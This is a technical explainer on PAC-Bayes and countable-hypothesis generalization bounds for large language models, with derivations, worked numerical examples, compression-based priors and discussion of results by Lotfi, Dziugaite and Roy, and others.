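# PAC-Bayes and Countable Hypothesis Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models

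## What a generalization bound says about a language model

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than it did on its training data. Statisticians have proved such theorems since the early 1970s, at first for simple classifiers. The classical theorems also hold for large neural networks, but the limits they give are too loose to be useful. PAC-Bayes bounds and countable hypothesis bounds do better because they depend on a model's description length, or on its distance from a reference distribution fixed in advance, instead of on its number of parameters. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that both kinds of bound are decades old. Researchers have computed informative values for large language models only since 2023.

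### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of size V. For GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, V is about 50,000. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each of the V tokens that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to give high probability to the tokens that did come next. A model with all its weights and settings fixed is a hypothesis, written h.

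The standard measure of error is the log loss. If the model h gave probability $p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ to the token $x_i$ that followed the earlier tokens $x_{<i}$, its loss on that token is

$$-\log_2 p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit. A probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits, and a probability of zero gives an infinite loss. If the loss is computed with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The loss on a document is the average over its tokens, in bits per token, which many papers call bits per dimension.

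Arithmetic coding, a compression method, can use a model's probabilities to store a text in almost exactly as many bits as the model's total log loss in bits on that text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *How much do language models memorize?* to measure what a model has stored. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, and measured a loss of 4.35 bits (3.01 nats) per token on held-out text. A model would have the same loss if it always spread its probability evenly over about 20 tokens that included the correct one.

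Top-k error, a cruder measure, is the share of positions where the true next token is not among the model's k most probable candidates.

Now take a sample of m data points $x_1, \dots, x_m$ from some source of text, and write $R(h, x)$ for the loss of h on one data point. The empirical risk is the average loss on the sample, and the population risk is the expected loss on a new data point from the same source:

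$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(h, x_i), \qquad R(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(h, X)].$$

The generalization gap is the difference $R(h) - \hat R(h)$ between the population risk and the empirical risk. Computing the empirical risk takes only the model and the sample, but computing the population risk would require the full distribution of the source, which nobody has.

If a hypothesis is fixed before anyone sees the sample, its two risks seldom differ by much, because an average over many independent data points is usually close to its expectation. This argument doesn't apply to a trained model, because training chooses h for its performance on the sample. If 1,000 people each guess the outcome of ten coin flips, at least one of them will probably get all ten right, but that record doesn't help predict how well the person will guess the next ten. The more candidates there are, the more of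 the best one's score may be luck.

A held-out test set avoids the problem because the model did not adapt to it. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommended that researchers report classification results with a bound computed from test data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) notes that bounds computed from training data are still much looser than test-set estimates. A training-set bound is therefore a poor measure of how good a model is, but people compute one to understand why the model generalizes. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, say that explaining generalization by some property of a network is incomplete unless a theorem turns that property into an informative number.

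### The form of a bound

Nearly all the bounds in this literature have one shape. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the sample,

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \text{complexity term}.$$

The complexity term allows for the possibility that a hypothesis fits the training sample well by luck. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) states that, in the general case, this term depends on the sample size m, the set of hypotheses, and δ. It shrinks as m grows and increases when training has a richer set of hypotheses to choose from. In the classical versions, the inequality holds for every hypothesis in the set at once, so it also covers the one that training selects. Such results are usually called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to the complexity term.

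The failure probability δ refers only to the random draw of the sample. Suppose 1,000 teams each drew a fresh sample from the same source, trained a model on it and computed a bound with δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 of the resulting inequalities would be false. Each team has a single inequality between two fixed numbers, the model's unknown population risk and the computed bound, and that inequality is either true or false. The 95 percent describes the procedure across samples, not the probability that a particular model's population risk lies below its computed bound. Confidence intervals work the same way, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes.

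Requiring more certainty loosens the bound only slightly, because δ usually enters through the logarithm of 1/δ. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises that logarithm from 3.0 to 6.9. In Dziugaite and Roy's bounds for small image classifiers, the logarithm was added to a quantity above 5,000.

### When a bound is vacuous

A valid bound can still be vacuous, meaning that a model that had learned nothing would satisfy it. The usual baseline for language models is uniform guessing, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary probability 1/V. Its log loss is $\log_2 V$ on every token and its top-k error is $1 - k/V$, so a bound at or above these values is vacuous.

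| Loss | Uniform guessing | Threshold for V near 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $\log_2 V$ | 15.6 bits per token |
| Top-1 error | $1 - 1/V$ | 99.998% |
| Top-10 error | $1 - 10/V$ | 99.98% |
| Top-100 error | $1 - 100/V$ | 99.80% |

A bound can be far above the model's actual loss. Lotfi and colleagues computed a bound of 70.76 bits per token for the small GPT-2 above when it was trained normally, without the compression they developed for such bounds. The model's loss on held-out text was 4.35, and uniform guessing would have scored 15.62.

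A model that used only token frequencies and ignored the context would clear the threshold. A "non-vacuous" bound therefore shows only that the model has learned something. Bounds of 15 bits and 5 bits both count as non-vacuous.

### Why bounds on the whole hypothesis space fail

The classical way to fill in the complexity term is to measure the whole set of hypotheses that an architecture can express. One such measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A set of yes-or-no classifiers shatters a group of points if, for every possible way of labelling those points, some classifier in the set produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest group that the set shatters. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways but can do this for no group of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The resulting complexity term,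 in the form Wilson gives, is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \log m}{m}},$$

so the bound becomes useful only when the sample is many times larger than d.

VC dimension can differ from parameter count. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the family of curves $\sin \alpha x$, which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, though, VC dimension grows with the number of weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that networks of the common ReLU type with $W$ weights in $L$ layers have VC dimension at most of order $WL \log W$, and that some networks come close to this bound.

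Dziugaite and Roy worked out what that means for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images. Their networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and the best known upper limits on their VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million. For the network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the complexity term is about 70 if d is 26 million and constants are ignored, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. If d is instead the number of parameters, 471,000, the term is still near 10. They note that 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous, because each unit has one weight for each of an image's 784 pixels, which gives 56,448 weights, slightly more than the number of training images.

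Rademacher complexity is a finer measure, because it takes account of the actual inputs. Assign each input a random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus one with equal chance, and ask how well the best hypothesis in the set H can match those signs:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_m(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i\, h(x_i)\right].$$

A set of hypotheses that can match any pattern of signs has a Rademacher complexity of 1. Wilson's statement of the bound includes twice this quantity, so a complexity of 1 adds 2 to the bound on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Whether the bound is informative for real networks therefore depends on whether they can fit random signs.

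Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one, and trained standard image networks on it without changing the training settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100 percent accuracy on the random labels and 9.78 percent on test images, which is about chance. The same network trained on the true labels, also without regularization, reached 100 percent in training and 85.75 percent on the test images. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels. Networks also fitted images of pure noise, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

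"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" also proves that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights, where d is now the number of input values, can reproduce any labelling of n points. For the CIFAR-10 training images, cropped as in the experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

The VC term in the classical bounds depends on the architecture and the sample size, and the Rademacher term also depends on the inputs. Neither depends on the true labels, so each has the same value for the random-label run as for the normal one. The generalization gap in the random-label run was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must allow for a gap that large in both runs, even though the gap in the normal run was 14 points.

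Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the set of hypotheses the training algorithm reaches is rich, even if it leaves out most of what the architecture can express, because the same algorithm, with the same settings, also reached hypotheses that fit random labels. A rich hypothesis set removes the guarantee of a small gap but does not make a large gap inevitable, so the experiment does not contradict the mathematics of the classical theory.

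Language models can memorize noise too, but the amount they store has a measured ceiling. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on strings of uniformly random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The rate depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers fitting random labels, and cautions that such figures record what training achieved and are not upper limits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold under 4 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. It could not have memorized that much random text, so the random-label argument is much weaker at this scale.

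The classical formulas fail even so. Putting 8 billion weights and 32 layers into the expression from Bartlett and colleagues gives a VC dimension of roughly 6 trillion, and with 15 trillion data points the complexity term is still above 3. (This is only indicative: the formula is for ReLU networks and not transformers, the constants are missing, and tokens in running text are not independent data points.)

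Zhang and colleagues concluded that "we have yet to discover a precise formal measure" by which such enormous models count as simple. Wilson disagrees, arguing that bounds that depend on the particular hypothesis found by training already provided such a measure. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy had already compared such bounds for the same architecture trained on true and random labels. Their PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate was 0.161 for true labels and 1.352 for random ones.

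## Countable hypothesis bounds: charging a model for its description length

Dziugaite and Roy's bound took different values for true and random labels because it depended on the hypothesis that training found. The countable hypothesis bound also depends on the hypothesis found, and its proof takes a few lines. Each hypothesis has its own complexity term, which is small if the hypothesis has a short description.

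### The proof

Start with a hypothesis h that someone fixed before drawing the sample. Its losses on the m data points are independent random numbers in an interval of width Δ, the loss range. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the probability that their average falls short of the expected loss by t or more:

$$P\big(R(h) \ge \hat R(h) + t\big) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{2mt^2}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

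Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log 1/\delta}{2m}}.$$

Logarithms without a base are natural. For an error rate between 0 and 1, with 10 million data points and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.0004.

A trained model does not meet the condition of being fixed beforehand, so Lotfi and colleagues prove the inequality for every hypothesis that training could have returned. They use the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of M possible hypotheses is allowed a failure probability of δ/M, the total is at most δ. In the formula, log(M/δ) replaces log(1/δ), so a thousand times as many candidates adds only 6.9 to the numerator under the square root.

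The shares need not be equal. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes δ as a "confidence budget" that one may divide unevenly. Give h the share δP(h), where the weights P(h) are non-negative and add up to at most 1. Each hypothesis then has its own margin t(h), which solves

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\,t(h)^2}{\Delta^2}\right) = \delta P(h).$$

By the union bound, the probability that any hypothesis at all exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares δP(h), which is at most δ. Solving for t(h) gives the countable hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h at once,

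$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log 1/\delta + \log 1/P(h)}{2m}}.$$

The weighting P is called the prior, though it need not express anyone's beliefs, and Seldin treats it as a device for the proof. "Countable" means that the hypotheses can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. Equal weights on an endless list can't add up to 1, but unequal weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do.

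Because the inequality holds for every hypothesis at once, it applies however the model was trained. But it assumes independent data points and a loss with a finite range, and language models satisfy neither condition without extra work.

Wilson argues that countable hypothesis bounds apply to neural networks, even though weights are usually treated as continuous, because a computer stores each weight with finite precision. Any given architecture therefore has finitely many possible networks. With 124 million weights of 16 bits each, there are about 2 to the power of 1.98 billion. Giving them all equal prior probability would make the bound useless, so the prior has to give the models that training finds far more probability than that.

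### Turning a code into a prior

Nobody could write down a weight for each of those models separately, but a file format assigns the weights implicitly. Suppose a code gives each hypothesis its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. This is a prefix code, and a decoder can tell where each string ends without a separator. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls an assignment of strings to hypotheses a description language. If $\ell(h)$ is the length of the string for h, Kraft's inequality states that

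$$\sum_{h} 2^{-\ell(h)} \;\le\; 1.$$

Each string can be read as the opening digits of a binary fraction. The string 10 then stands for the numbers from 1/2 up to 3/4, an interval of width 1/4, and a string of length $\ell$ stands for an interval of width $2^{-\ell}$. Two such intervals overlap only if one string is the beginning of the other. This never happens in a prefix code, so the intervals fit side by side between 0 and 1 and their widths add up to at most 1.

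It follows that $P(h) = 2^{-\ell(h)}$ is a valid prior, and $\log 1/P(h) = \ell(h) \log 2$. Each extra bit of description halves the hypothesis's share of δ and adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the numerator in the bound. Conversely, *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) notes that an optimal code for a prior P takes $\log_2 1/P(h)$ bits to specify h. Choosing a prior is therefore equivalent to choosing a file format for the hypotheses.

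Seldin illustrates the bound with decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree of depth d has $2^d$ leaves, each labeled yes or no. All trees of depth d together get a share of $1/2^{d+1}$, which they divide equally. Encoding a tree this way takes d + 1 bits for the depth and one bit for each leaf. With 10,000 data points and δ = 0.05, a tree of depth 3 takes 12 bits and has a complexity term of 0.02, while a tree of depth 10 takes 1,035 bits and has a term of 0.19. The shallow tree has a tight bound even though the hypothesis set contains trees of every depth and therefore has infinite VC dimension.

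### The Solomonoff prior and why it needs a stand-in

Some codes suit neural networks better than others. The most general choice goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964 and uses computer programs as descriptions. The prefix-free Kolmogorov complexity K(h|A) is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs h when given the architecture A. "Prefix-free" means that no valid program is the beginning of another. The Solomonoff prior is

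$$P(h) = \frac{2^{-K(h|A)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{h} 2^{-K(h|A)} \le 1,$$

where Kraft's inequality guarantees that Z is at most 1. Dividing by Z can only raise P(h), so log 1/P(h) is at most K(h|A) log 2. (Lotfi and colleagues and Wilson write the prior as $P(h) \le 2^{-K(h|A)}$. Taken literally, that points the wrong way, since it makes log 1/P(h) at least K(h|A) log 2. The form with Z gives the direction that the bound needs.)

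The choice of programming language matters little for a large model. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a compiler between them, which Wilson puts in the kilobytes. One kilobyte is 8,000 bits, less than 1 percent of a million-bit description.

No program can compute K for every possible output. Suppose one could. A few more lines of code would make it go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds one billion bits. The extended program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program of that length can produce, which is a contradiction.

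An upper limit on K is easy to get, because any program that outputs h is at least as long as the shortest one. A saved model file, together with a fixed program that loads it, will do. If C(h) is the size of the file in bits, then

$$\log \frac{1}{P(h)} \;\le\; 2\log C(h) + C(h)\log 2.$$

C(h) is the compressed size. The extra term, 2 log C(h), is there because ordinary files do not form a prefix code: one file can be the beginning of a longer one. Writing the length of the file in front of it solves this, provided that the length is in a format that marks its own end. The Elias gamma code is such a format. It writes a number in binary and puts in front of it one zero fewer than the number has digits, which takes about $2 \log_2 C(h)$ bits, or 2 log C(h) in natural units. (The exact length can be one bit more, which makes no practical difference.)

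The length marker for a file of one million bits takes 39 bits. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use the Elias delta code, which takes 28. They compute bounds for small updates to models that judge whether text is safe. Some of those updates take fewer than 100 bits, so the length marker is a noticeable part of the total.

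### Quantization and arithmetic coding

Lotfi and colleagues first train far fewer parameters than the model has weights, then compress those parameters.

Quantization replaces each number with the nearest of a few permitted values, called levels. Lotfi and colleagues try 11 and 17 levels. K-means clustering sets the initial levels, and a final phase of training adjusts the levels and the numbers together so that rounding degrades the model less.

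Arithmetic coding then stores the resulting list of levels as it does text, using each level's frequency as its probability. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the levels in proportion to their frequencies. It keeps the part that belongs to the first entry in the list, divides that part in the same proportions for the next entry, and so on. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole list. A common level shrinks the interval only a little, so it adds few binary digits. The total length is again close to the sum of $-\log_2$ of the entries' probabilities. *Information Capacity* (2025) puts the overhead at about one bit for the whole sequence, plus a small amount for finite-precision arithmetic.

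The saving can be large. A fixed-length format needs 5 bits per entry to distinguish 17 levels. If 90 percent of the entries had the same level and the rest were spread evenly over the other 16, arithmetic coding would need only 0.87 bits per entry.

The empirical risk in the bound has to be that of the quantized model, because that is the model in the file. Coarser quantization shortens the file but usually raises the empirical risk, and the best balance depends on the sample size m. In one set of experiments by Lamb and colleagues, storing each number in 2 bits gave better average bounds than 4 bits on datasets of 792 and 1,344 examples. On datasets of about 29,000 and 300,000 examples, 4 bits did better, because the same saving in file size lowers the bound less when m is large.

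*Requential Coding* (2026) gets a valid compressed size without quantization by building a code from training data that models generate themselves. Its bounds are better than those from an idealized 4-bit quantization that loses no accuracy, except for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

### What counts toward the compressed size

The file must contain enough for a decoder to rebuild the exact predictor using only what people had fixed before they saw the sample.

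| Item | Does it count toward C(h)? |
|---|---|
| Quantized weights | Yes |
| The values of the levels and their frequencies | Yes |
| Settings tuned on the sample | Yes: $\log_2 N$ bits for a choice among N options listed in advance |
| Architecture | No, if fixed beforehand |
| Random starting weights | No, if the seed of the random number generator was fixed beforehand |
| The program that decodes the file | No, if fixed beforehand |

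Tuned settings add very little to the description length. Lotfi and colleagues search over six sizes and two ranks for their restricted form of training, three learning rates, two numbers of levels and eight strengths of prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with uniform ones. Recording which of the 576 combinations was chosen takes 10 bits. Including the learning rate makes the bound slightly looser than necessary, since a decoder can rebuild the model without it.

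Side information matters more when the trained part is small. For one update to an 8-billion-parameter model, Lamb and colleagues needed 64 bits for the trained numbers and 512 bits for the scale factors that convert them back from their quantized form. Using one scale factor for all 32 layers, instead of one per layer, cut the total from 576 bits to 80. They also count the random seed, although they kept it the same in every run.

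Items fixed beforehand add nothing to the description length unless they are later tuned on the sample. A researcher who trained a model from 1,000 different seeds and kept the best one would have to add 10 bits to record the seed.

### A worked example

This example uses a sample of 10 million independent documents and a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The loss is the fraction of a document's tokens that the model's top guess gets wrong, so Δ = 1, and we set δ = 0.05.

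At 16 bits per weight, C(h) is 1.984 billion bits, or 248 megabytes. Multiplying by log 2 gives 1.375 billion. The other two terms in the numerator are negligible, so the complexity term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.375 \times 10^9}{2 \times 10^7}} \approx 8.3,$$

although the error rate cannot exceed 1. If a code of one million bits (125 kilobytes) described the model, the three parts of the numerator would be 693,147 for the file, 28 for its length marker and 3 for the failure probability. The complexity term would be 0.19.

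| Description of the model | C(h) in bits | Bits per document | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 1.984 billion | 198 | 8.3 |
| 4 bits per weight | 496 million | 50 | 4.1 |
| 1 bit per weight | 124 million | 12 | 2.1 |
| Ten-million-bit code | 10 million | 1 | 0.59 |
| One-million-bit code | 1 million | 0.1 | 0.19 |

The bound depends mainly on the number of bits in the file per document in the sample. For an error rate, the complexity term alone reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per document. Here that is 29 million bits, or less than a quarter of a bit per weight, so even storing every weight in a single bit would give a vacuous bound. Quantizing a normally trained model is therefore not enough at this sample size, which is why Lotfi and colleagues also restrict training. Because of the square root, halving the complexity term requires a file a quarter as long or a sample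 four times as large.

A useful bound requires a low error rate on the sample as well as a low complexity term. If the million-bit model got 75 percent of tokens wrong on the sample, the bound on its population risk would be 94 percent, which is not far below the 99.998 percent risk of uniform guessing.

### Testing the bound on hard cases

The prior P must be chosen before seeing the data. Suppose someone trains a model and then sets P(h) = 1 for that model and 0 for all others. The complexity term drops to 0.0004, the value it would have if the model had been fixed before the sample was drawn. For a model that had memorized its sample, the resulting inequality would be false. The proof fails where it applies Hoeffding's inequality, which, as Seldin points out, requires a failure probability δP(h) that does not depend on the data. Putting the trained weights inside the decoding program and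 then reporting a file of zero bits would be the same mistake.

Lamb and colleagues stress that the prior must be independent of the sample but not of the source the sample comes from, so it may depend on other data. They treat a pretrained model as part of the decoder and count only the description length of the update they trained on the sample. Their bounds therefore measure the complexity of the update, not of the whole model. The choice of code may also depend on the sample, provided that the file records the choice. Lamb and colleagues store each update either as is or after Brotli compression, whichever is shorter, and add one bit to show which they used.

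Seldin gives the example of a lookup table that predicts, from a student's ID number, whether that student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the hypothesis set contains every possible table, and the sample consists of n random draws. Some table fits the sample perfectly. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and the table's answers for them are no better than chance, so its population risk is at least 1/4. Describing a table takes one bit per student, or 2n bits, which makes the complexity term at least $\sqrt{\log 2}$, about 0.83. The bound holds, but it is above the 0.5 risk of random guessing, so it gives no useful guarantee for a table that memorizes the sample.

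A language model that stored its training documents word for word would have a far worse bound. At 4 bits per token, a 500-token document takes 2,000 bits, and the complexity term for an error rate would be about 26 regardless of the number of documents.

The argument extends beyond tables. Fewer than $2^k$ hypotheses can have descriptions shorter than k bits, because there are fewer than $2^k$ such strings. If a sample has m random yes-or-no labels, the probability that any of those hypotheses matches all of them is less than $2^{k-m}$. This is below one in a million when k is at least 20 less than m. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes from the bound for finite sets that a hypothesis described in far fewer bits than there are labels is unlikely to encode random labels. A good fit from a hypothesis with a short description is therefore evidence of a real pattern.

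The bound does not require a correct prior, and Wilson lists the belief that it does as a common misconception. The prior need not have generated the data, and training need not use it. If the code suits the trained model badly, the file is longer and the bound is looser, but the bound still holds. In the worked example, a code that wasted a million bits would raise the complexity term from 0.19 to 0.26. A prior that gave the model no weight would make the bound infinite, which is true but useless. A loose bound therefore does not show that a model is complex, since a better code might describe the same model in far fewer bits.

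### Occam learning and structural risk minimization

In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that a learning algorithm predicts well on new examples if it returns a hypothesis that is consistent with every training example and substantially shorter than the data. They named such algorithms after Occam's razor. Later work showed that, for many kinds of concept, an Occam algorithm exists whenever the concepts are learnable. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* replaced the length of the hypothesis with its Kolmogorov complexity, which reduces the number of examples the theorem requires.

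For a hypothesis that makes no errors on the sample, the proof doesn't need Hoeffding's inequality. If its population error rate is above ε, it gets m independent examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon m}$ equal to δP(h) gives

$$R(h) \;\le\; \frac{\log 1/P(h) + \log 1/\delta}{m}$$

for every error-free hypothesis. There is no square root, and for a million-bit code and 10 million data points the result is 0.07 instead of 0.19. Language models cannot use this version, because the next token is often impossible to predict with certainty and no short model gets every one right.

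Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimization divides a large hypothesis set into classes and selects the hypothesis with the lowest sum of empirical risk and a complexity term for its class. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) applies this to countable sets to derive minimum description length, the rule of preferring hypotheses that fit well and have short descriptions. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* turns the countable hypothesis bound into a learning algorithm that sets δ to 1/m and returns the classifier with the lowest bound. The paper proves that this classifier's error approaches the lowest error in the set as the sample grows.

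Researchers who compute bounds for language models seldom go that far. They train on the usual log loss and then choose the amount of compression that gives the best bound. According to Wilson, people have mostly used structural risk minimization to keep the VC dimension down, which favours models of intermediate size. He argues instead for very flexible models with a preference for simple solutions. The countable hypothesis bound allows this even if the hypothesis set contains every possible computer program, because the size of the set does not appear in the formula.

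## PAC-Bayes bounds: charging for a distribution over models

The countable hypothesis bound penalizes every bit of a model's description, including bits that don't affect its predictions. Many weights in a trained network can change slightly without changing what the network predicts, but the description has to record one exact value for each. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid part of this penalty because they apply to a probability distribution over hypotheses, which can cover all the weight settings that work about equally well. They also allow continuous weights without rounding.

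As before, the prior P must not depend on the sample. The posterior Q is any distribution chosen after seeing the sample, by any method. Its two risks are averages over hypotheses drawn from Q:

$$R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}[R(h)], \qquad \hat R(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}[\hat R(h)].$$

We can think of Q as a randomized predictor that draws new weights for each prediction. R(Q), called the Gibbs risk, is the predictor's expected loss.

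### McAllester's bound and the small-kl bound

The cost of Q is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\left[\log \frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right],$$

where Q(h) and P(h) are densities if the weights are continuous. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives probability to hypotheses that P rules out.

David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in 1998 and 1999, after related work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, gives the 1999 theorem for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

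$$R(Q) \;\le\; \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\log m + 8}{2m-1}}.$$

Because the inequality holds for every Q at once, one may search for the Q that gives the lowest bound.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger found a tighter version soon afterwards. It measures the gap between the two risks with the "small kl",

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\,\big(\log q - \log p\big) + (1-q)\,\big(\log(1-q) - \log(1-p)\big),$$

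which is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. The version most researchers now use comes from Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a note first circulated in 2004:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}.$$

The resulting upper bound on R(Q) is the largest p for which kl(R̂(Q)‖p) does not exceed the right-hand side, which a computer can find by numerical search. Since kl(q‖p) is at least 2(q − p)², the inequality implies a square-root bound like McAllester's with smaller constants.

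The small-kl form helps most when the empirical risk is low. If the empirical risk is zero and the right-hand side is c, the square-root form gives a bound of √(c/2), while the small-kl form gives 1 − e^(−c), which is close to c when c is small. For one of Dziugaite and Roy's networks, c was about 0.094 and the empirical risk was 0.028. The small-kl form gives the published bound of 0.161, while the square-root form would have given 0.245.

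Maurer replaced log(2m) with log(2√m) and m − 1 with m. This barely changes the bound at a given failure probability, but with 10,000 data points, the same bound that used to have a failure probability of 1/100 now has one below 1/10,000. Refining the formula further may bring little improvement. Alquier cites work by Foong and colleagues suggesting that no other measure of the gap gives a smaller bound in expectation, apart from the logarithmic term.

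### The proof

The proof starts with a single hypothesis h that does not depend on the sample. Maurer shows that, for m of at least 8,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}}\left[e^{\,m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\right] \le 2\sqrt m.$$

This holds for every such h, so it also holds on average when h comes from the prior. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the order of the two averages can be swapped. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expectation with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

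$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\,m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\right] \le \frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}.$$

So far the argument involves only the prior. The change-of-measure inequality, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, extends it to Q. For any function φ of the hypothesis and any Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\varphi(h)}\right].$$

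To derive it, rewrite the average over P as an average over Q in which each hypothesis has the extra factor P(h)/Q(h). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\varphi(h)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\varphi(h) - \log\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

Now let φ(h) be m times kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)). Combining the last two results gives

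$$m\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))\right] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}.$$

Because kl is convex, the kl between the average risks is at most the average kl. Dividing by m completes the proof.

Change of measure replaces the union bound used in the countable case. The only probabilistic step is the inequality about the prior, which does not involve Q. If that inequality holds for a sample, the bound holds for every Q, regardless of how Q was chosen.

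### What the KL cost measures

Suppose Q is a point mass, which gives all its probability to one hypothesis h. The average in the KL formula then has a single term, so the KL divergence is log 1/P(h), the same as in the countable hypothesis bound. The PAC-Bayes bound differs only by the extra log(2√m), a negligible 8.8 for 10 million data points. If the prior is continuous, however, the KL divergence of a point mass is infinite, because specifying an exact real number takes infinitely many digits.

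Spreading Q over many good hypotheses lowers the cost, and *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* explains the saving in terms of codes. Take 1,024 weight settings that predict equally well, each with prior probability 2⁻³⁰. Naming one of them takes 30 bits. A sender who doesn't care which one the receiver gets can let 10 bits of some other message decide. A receiver who knows the list of 1,024 can recover those 10 bits from the choice, so the net cost is 20 bits. The KL formula gives the same answer: Q(h) is 2⁻¹⁰, and the base-2 logarithm of 2⁻¹⁰/2⁻³⁰ is 20. In general,

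$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = H(Q,P) - H(Q),$$

where the cross entropy H(Q,P) is the average cost of naming a hypothesis drawn from Q, and the entropy H(Q) is the amount that indifference returns.

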